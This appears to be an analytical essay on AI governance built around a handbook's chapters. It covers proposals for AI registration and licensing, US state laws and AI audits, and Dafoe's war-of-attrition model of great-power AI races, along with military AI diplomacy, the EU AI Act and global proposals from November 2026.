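Two chapters in the handbook's third part concern how a government might do this. Valerie Hudson, one of the editors, wrote chapter 14, on a regulatory ecosystem for AI decision-making. She described such a scheme in a May 2023 opinion piece for the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper. The scheme covers AI that makes or assists decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan, a government benefit or a medical diagnosis.

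Hudson starts from three rights: to know when one is dealing with an AI system, to appeal its decision to a human with the authority to change it, and to sue for harm. She illustrates the right of appeal with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifting video. When two detectives compared Williams with the footage, one said, "I guess the computer got it wrong." The case supports her argument that a human can catch a machine's mistake, though this one was unusually easy to catch because the detectives could compare his face with the footage. A clerk reviewing a rejected loan application has no such direct way to check the decision.

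To protect these rights, Hudson wants a federal agency, probably within the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. Before anyone deploys a system, its vendor or developer would have to register it. The agency would check that the company had:

- tested the system internally and through a third party, both for whether it works and for whether it is legal;
- built a way for people to appeal;
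- archived the code;
- bought insurance.

The system would then get an identification number, which the people it affects could look up. The agency could fine companies and order them to withdraw a harmful system quickly. Any update would have to be registered and tested again. A national standards board would certify the private firms that did the testing.

In *Legal Elements of an AI Regulatory Permit Program*, Brian Higgins (2022), a lawyer at the American firm Blank Rome, describes a permit program in which government officials control access to the market. A system could operate commercially only if it met technical and other standards, and if its owner showed that the risks would stay within acceptable levels. The owner would also have to keep meeting conditions specific to each permit. Higgins models the program partly on existing American permit schemes and compares it with a proposed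 approach to AI medical devices and with the European Commission's draft rules. He concludes that differences in enforcement could matter a great deal for reducing risk.

In her newspaper piece, Hudson proposes that the agency mainly check whether a company has taken the required steps, including testing. Higgins would have officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. His proposal would protect the public more if the officials are competent, but their job would be harder. They could compare a lending system's error rates across groups of applicants, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and its developer may revise it every few weeks. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues question whether registration, licensing and audits are feasible, and warn that lawyers sometimes propose regulation that may be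 technically impossible.

Licences also keep people out, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* illustrates with the English alehouse, which needed a licence from 1552 because Parliament wanted to control drunken disorder. A licence primarily excludes people, but its conditions are more informative. This suggests a compromise in which the government could impose the conditions on every developer without deciding who may enter the market.

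In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI. According to Lawfare, developers under such a system would register with a government body and follow set practices when training and deploying their models.

State laws in 2026 look more like the compromise. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

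The registration and fines resemble Hudson's proposal, but New York registers companies, whereas she would register each system before its release. Neither state makes a developer wait for an official to approve a model. The fines are also modest. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Hudson's agency could take the product off the market, which a company would find much harder to treat as a routine expense.

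### Audits and their consequences

Hudson's scheme relies on private testers, so it would work only as well as their audits. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, wrote the handbook's chapter 25, on the form, process and consequences of AI audits. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field that she later co-wrote, defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable. The auditors can work for the company that built the system if they are separate enough from the engineers.

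Under their definitions, an *internal* auditor has a contract with the company under examination, even if the auditor is a separate firm. An *external* auditor, such as a journalist or an academic, has no contract. Internal auditors can usually see more, but the company often chooses and pays them. External auditors can choose their own targets, but they struggle to get information and may face retaliation when they publish. Some have to examine an open-source stand-in for the product. Auditors studying the exam-monitoring software Proctorio, for example, tested the open-source model it was built on.

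Auditors usually begin by identifying what harm might occur and to whom. They then choose a standard, which may be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as a legal threshold for hiring. They measure the system against it and take the results to people who might act on them, though often nobody does. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors sought. Product recalls, redesigns and bans were fairly uncommon. The academic sample comes mainly from computing conferences, so it may understate the influence of studies in more prominent journals.

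An earlier paper on the same problem, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make algorithms accountable. It argues that outsiders will have a meaningful role only if people pay sustained attention to the design of the institutions around them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends that the law require independent audits against clear standards and disclosure of key findings, so that other experts can check them.

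Access has since improved a good deal, at least for a few organisations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both arrangements resemble Shevlane's suggestion that developers give trusted researchers deeper access if they keep sensitive details private.

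Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners answer to the state, which can act on what they find, whereas METR can only publish. METR is a separate organisation, but because it works under an agreement with Anthropic, it is closer to an internal auditor in Birhane and colleagues' terms. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so the company still decides who gets close access.

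An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is the first state law of its kind and comes close to what Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended, although this doesn't show that legislators were following them. Voluntary audits should begin sooner. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Birhane and colleagues would class these outside auditors as internal because the companies will be hiring them.

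## International competition and global institutions

Scholars of international relations say that states exist in *anarchy* because no authority above them can make and enforce laws, so each state relies in the end on force. New York can fine an AI developer that breaks its laws, but nobody can fine the United States or China. Anarchy can produce a *security dilemma*, in which a state arms itself to feel safer and its neighbours feel less safe and arm themselves too. Dafoe regards rivalry between great powers as the hardest conflict for AI governance to deal with. Even when governments agree on a goal, they may not act together to achieve it. They agree that nuclear war would be terrible, yet when Dafoe wrote they kept about 2,000 warheads on high alert.

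Military AI is under the same competitive pressure. The US Department of Defense long gave priority to keeping a human "in the loop" to control weapons. But even supporters of that policy conceded that people can't react fast enough when a response has to be instant. A state that insists on human control may therefore lose to one that doesn't.

Dafoe prefers the term "AI race" to "AI arms race", which he finds misleading because most of the competition is over chips, supply chains, scientific talent and prestige. He fears that governments will come to see the race as decisive, as they saw nuclear technology in 1945, and will deploy powerful systems that aren't fully reliable. He worries most about cyber conflict, where speed matters so much that armed forces would take people out of decision-making. They would also have reason to deploy systems on a large scale, so one unexpected behaviour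 could do damage in many places.

### How much risk would rivals accept?

Dafoe starts from a game called the *war of attrition*. Two players compete for a prize while losses mount for both, and whoever holds out longer wins. The other player recovers none of its losses. In an AI race, the mounting loss is the risk of disaster that both sides run until one backs down.

Suppose the prize is worth some amount *v* to a player, where *v* can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. Each player knows their own *v* but not the rival's. Holding out a little longer costs a little more, but the rival might give up in the meantime. A player should quit when the extra cost outweighs that chance of winning. If both players reason this way, a player's quitting point *b*(*v*) rises with *v* at the rate *v*/(1 − *v*), which gives:

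*b*(*v*) = −*v* − ln(1 − *v*)

Both players pay until the first one quits. A player with value *v* therefore expects to pay *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of *v*. This is one third of the prize's average value, 1/2.

Dafoe applies this result to a leader who sees existential stakes, and for whom winning would be as large a gain as nuclear war would be a loss. He concludes that the leader "should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war". But one third is what players pay on average. It isn't the most that any player would accept, as a few values show:

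| Value of the prize | Cost at which the player quits | Quitting cost as a share of the prize | Cost the player expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 39% | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 101% | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 1.40 | 156% | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 3.62 | 365% | 0.49 |

A player whose *v* is above about 0.80 is willing to pay more than the prize is worth to them. This is rational within the game because a player can't recover past costs, so only the next small cost and the chance of winning matter. In about 4 per cent of contests, both players have values that high, and the loser pays more than the prize was worth to them.

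A leader who sees existential stakes presumably belongs near the bottom of the table. That leader would expect to give up about half the value of the prize, and far more against an equally determined rival. Dafoe takes some comfort that rational players "don't race all the way to the bottom", but that is true only on average.

I would not replace his 33 per cent with a higher figure, though, because the game is a poor guide to exact probabilities.

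The cost in the game has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. The game also assumes that the prize remains after players incur the cost, but a nuclear war would probably leave no prize to win. The model does support the less exact claim that two rational leaders could knowingly run a large risk of catastrophe.

Dafoe gives several reasons why real leaders might do worse. They would be playing for the first time, without a shared understanding of the game. He cites a joke among economists that the quickest way to raise $100 is to auction $10 and make every bidder pay, because some people won't see the trap until they have bid. Leaders may also be overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or fear that backing down would end their rule. The risks are unfamiliar and hard to estimate, and each side may be unable to see how much risk the other is taking. If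 experts disagree about what makes AI safe, each side may believe that its own systems are safer than its rival's, and take more risks because it overestimates the rival's recklessness.

### Ways out of a race

One side can stop racing because it thinks the risk is too high. Better information about the risks makes this more likely, and so does anything that lets a leader withdraw without humiliation. A rival who expects the other side to give way may push harder, but Dafoe thinks the overall risk usually still falls. A state could also try to end the race by force, but he warns that this can be as dangerous as the race itself.

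The alternative is an agreement, which requires the parties to settle which actions are too risky, find a way to observe compliance, and create incentives to comply, usually sanctions. Observing compliance involves a *transparency–security trade-off*, because each side must reveal enough to reassure the other without making itself easier to attack. The trade-off looks especially severe for cyber-weapons, because an inspector who reads a cyber-weapon's code may learn how to block or copy it, whereas inspectors can count missiles without learning how to stop them.

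Third-party institutions could help, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does by checking on nuclear activities and the World Trade Organization does by ruling on trade disputes. A similar body for AI could examine secret material and report only whether a state had complied. It could also set safety standards and give countries a safer way to compete for prestige. Dafoe also considers a body that directly controls dangerous materials and activities, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946, though he admits this is far from current politics. He warns that too much central power could lead to global totalitarianism.

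Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent, but Dafoe lists six reasons, from earlier work with Waqar Zaidi, why military AI is likely to be harder to control:

| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Easier to separate from peaceful uses | Harder to separate from beneficial uses |
| Non-military value | Much smaller | Very large, both economic and scientific |
| Diffusion | Fewer countries have the assets and skills | Assets and skills are spread around the world |
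| Understanding the risks | Easier | Harder |
| Verification and control | Outsiders can detect tests, and fuel and centrifuges are chokepoints | Cyber-weapons are hard to detect, and computer hardware has many civilian uses |
| Gains from further progress | Level off once a state can retaliate after any attack | May stay high, which encourages more racing |

The last contrast matters most for the race model because it suggests that an AI race may have no natural end. As an example of gains that level off, Dafoe says that a 300th warhead adds little and that this is why China kept fewer than 300 for almost six decades. China has since built well over 300, so the gains from more warheads may not level off as neatly as he suggests.

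Hardware is the most promising thing to control, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Dafoe mentions American efforts to stop the Dutch company ASML from exporting its most advanced chip-making technology to China. Export controls also encourage the targeted country to find substitutes. Zhang (2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its V4 model in April 2026 as part of Beijing's push for self-sufficiency in AI, from software to chips.

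Later researchers haven't settled on a design for an agreement. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification, and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI with broadly human-level abilities. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, but the first row of the table suggests that this distinction would be very hard to draw.

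### Who takes part in talks on military AI

In the handbook's section on international politics, chapter 44, by Elsa Kania and Justin Key Canfil, maps which states take part in discussions of military AI governance. Participation matters because an agreement can't restrain a state that stays out of it. It has changed a good deal since the chapter was written, and the United States' participation has changed the most.

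In November 2023 the United States was leading one of these efforts, a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that the declaration contained ten measures and that China had not joined. By February 2026 the American position had changed. The United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on the responsible use of military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the handbook's chapter 45 on AI and the balance of power, also noted the shift. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, he and Kahn describe the two countries as increasingly detached from the summits, "at least for the moment".

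Middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea lead the summits. The A Coruña document calls for compliance with the law, sustained human involvement and help for countries with less expertise. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese foreign policy institute, sees value in a forum where governments, companies and researchers can try out safeguards that have stalled at the United Nations (UN). Such a forum does seem valuable, but the security dilemma is worst between the states that didn't sign the document.

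States have held UN talks for more than a decade on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, these talks have taken place mainly under a 1981 convention on certain conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a rule that everyone else wants. Bode et al. (2023) examined the practices of China, Russia and the United States and found that their differing approaches made agreement difficult in such a forum. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), SIPRI expected the end of 2026 to be a turning point, because the expert group's mandate would expire and the convention's members would hold a review conference.

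A broader UN exchange on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Many governments from all regions attended, but Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) notes that the United States, Israel and most of the big technology companies in the field took no active part. Just Security, an online journal, found support in Geneva for a universal forum based at the UN, but reluctance among the great powers to make rules jointly.

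Chapter 49, by Zoe Stanley-Lockman and Lena Trabucco, examines NATO's role in the responsible military use of AI. Allies already share secrets, so they face a less severe trade-off between transparency and security. But an agreement among allies does little to reassure Russia or China, and might alarm them if it made NATO's forces more effective. Trabucco's later chapter for another handbook, *Challenges to the governance and regulation of military AI* (2026), names largely the same obstacles as Dafoe does: sovereignty, strategic competition, dual use, weak enforcement and the lack of a global consensus.

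### How much is it worth to lead?

The race model depends on how much leaders value the prize, and Jeffrey Ding's work gives them a reason to value it less. His chapter 43 contrasts techno-nationalist and techno-globalist views of AI in US–China relations. In *Bringing techno-globalism back*, a talk on the same theme, he describes techno-nationalism as the assumption that the nation-state is the key unit for understanding technology. He objects that technology advances in a globalising world. He calls his own version of techno-globalism "romantically realist", and it doesn't hold that borders have stopped mattering, a claim he considers an easy target.

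Ding has since argued, in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on how well a country spreads new technology through its economy. If he is right, a country that reaches some milestone a few months late hasn't lost much. In the war of attrition, a leader whose valuation of the prize fell from 0.8 to 0.4 would quit at a cost of 0.11 instead of 0.81 if the rival's strategy stayed the same. The argument would be weaker if a short lead in AI let a country speed up its research and pull further ahead, which leads in earlier technologies did not do to the same extent.

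Governments have mostly acted as techno-nationalists. Zhang reports that in April 2026 China blocked Meta's proposed purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins. The American record is less consistent. In August 2025 the United States began to require Nvidia and AMD to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chips bound for China in return for export licences. In *Divergence without divorce*, an opinion piece in a Chinese state-run newspaper, Chen and Chen (2025) complain that this policy favours revenue over reducing risk. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but the complaint has some force, since the fee does not make the chips less useful to an army.

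### The European Union's rules

The European Union (EU) shows what a supranational institution can do when its members give it legal power. In *The ghost of AI governance past, present and future* (chapter 46), Stix (2022) traces EU policy from the European Parliament's early work on robotics to the proposed AI Act, and presents it as a fairly coherent series of steps towards "trustworthy AI".

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a *regulation*, a type of EU law that binds people and companies without each member state having to pass its own version. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains, companies outside the EU must also comply if the results of their AI systems affect people inside it. The EU doesn't need a treaty for this because foreign companies want European customers.

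The EU's coherent planning did not prepare it for the rise of generative AI. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) writes that the technology's popularity in late 2022 "largely blindsided" the people working on EU policy. The proposal regulated AI largely by use, listing prohibited and high-risk uses, and a general-purpose chatbot fits neither list well. Policymakers quickly changed their approach, and the final Act has separate provisions for general-purpose models. It also lets officials update its lists, though Schiff expects major changes to be harder now that the Act is law. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, thought the success of the general-purpose provisions might depend more on how well European institutions perform than on the text.

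The Act is therefore a good precedent for commercial AI, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU members kept control over those systems, even though they trust each other far more than the United States and China do.

### Countries outside the main agreements

Chapter 48, by Marie-Therese Png, is about the critical roles of the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) in AI governance. So far these countries have had few opportunities to play those roles. In 2024 the UN compared membership of the seven most important international AI initiatives and found that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, belonged to all of them and about a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN body that made the comparison, recounts this finding in *Architecture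 Without an Architect?* (2026).

States can be invited to international talks and still struggle to take part. *Strained missions* (Bhila, 2024) finds that this has happened to many small states from the Global South in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, although those weapons especially threaten them. More forums could make this worse, because states need diplomats who understand the subject at each one. Schiff notes that a centralised system could be simpler to take part in, but that separate institutions are less vulnerable to a single failure or to capture by a powerful interest.

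Soliman (2025), in *Global South and Middle Power Perspectives on AI in the Military Domain*, argues that excluding these countries risks an unstable system and greater geopolitical tension. The case for including them grows stronger as AI spreads. If only two countries could build dangerous systems, a deal between them might be enough, but Dafoe expects AI to be much more widely dispersed than nuclear technology. The countries now outside the agreements would then have to help enforce them.

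### The proposals of November 2026

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examines how states cooperate multilaterally on AI as a general purpose technology. It is a chapter in a 2026 handbook devoted entirely to global AI governance, edited by Furendal and Lundgren. Their *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines global governance broadly enough to cover informal norms and networks as well as treaties. Small groups can agree quickly, while the UN includes almost every state but moves slowly. In November 2026, a small group and the UN each produced a proposal.

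Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. By Dafoe's standards for an agreement, the Paris Call lets others observe some of what companies do, but it doesn't define what is too risky or give anyone a strong incentive to comply.

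Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Independent oversight is similar to the third-party institution Dafoe has in mind, and a universal framework would include the hundred or so states that had joined none of the main initiatives.

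The timetable looks very optimistic. When governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, Chesterman recalls, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. He thinks major changes to global institutions usually require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows that governments can sometimes act quickly without a war. In mid-2026, Chesterman also saw signs that governments were starting to reconsider their positions because of concern about cybersecurity after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model.

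He also objects that writers on global governance often say what "we" should do about AI, when a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast to build and when to release it. This objection applies to Dafoe's model too, because the only two players in its race are states. A real agreement would also have to bind the companies, either because they signed it, as ten did in Paris, or because their governments made them comply. The US and Chinese governments have the power to make companies comply, but each would want to know that the other was doing the same.
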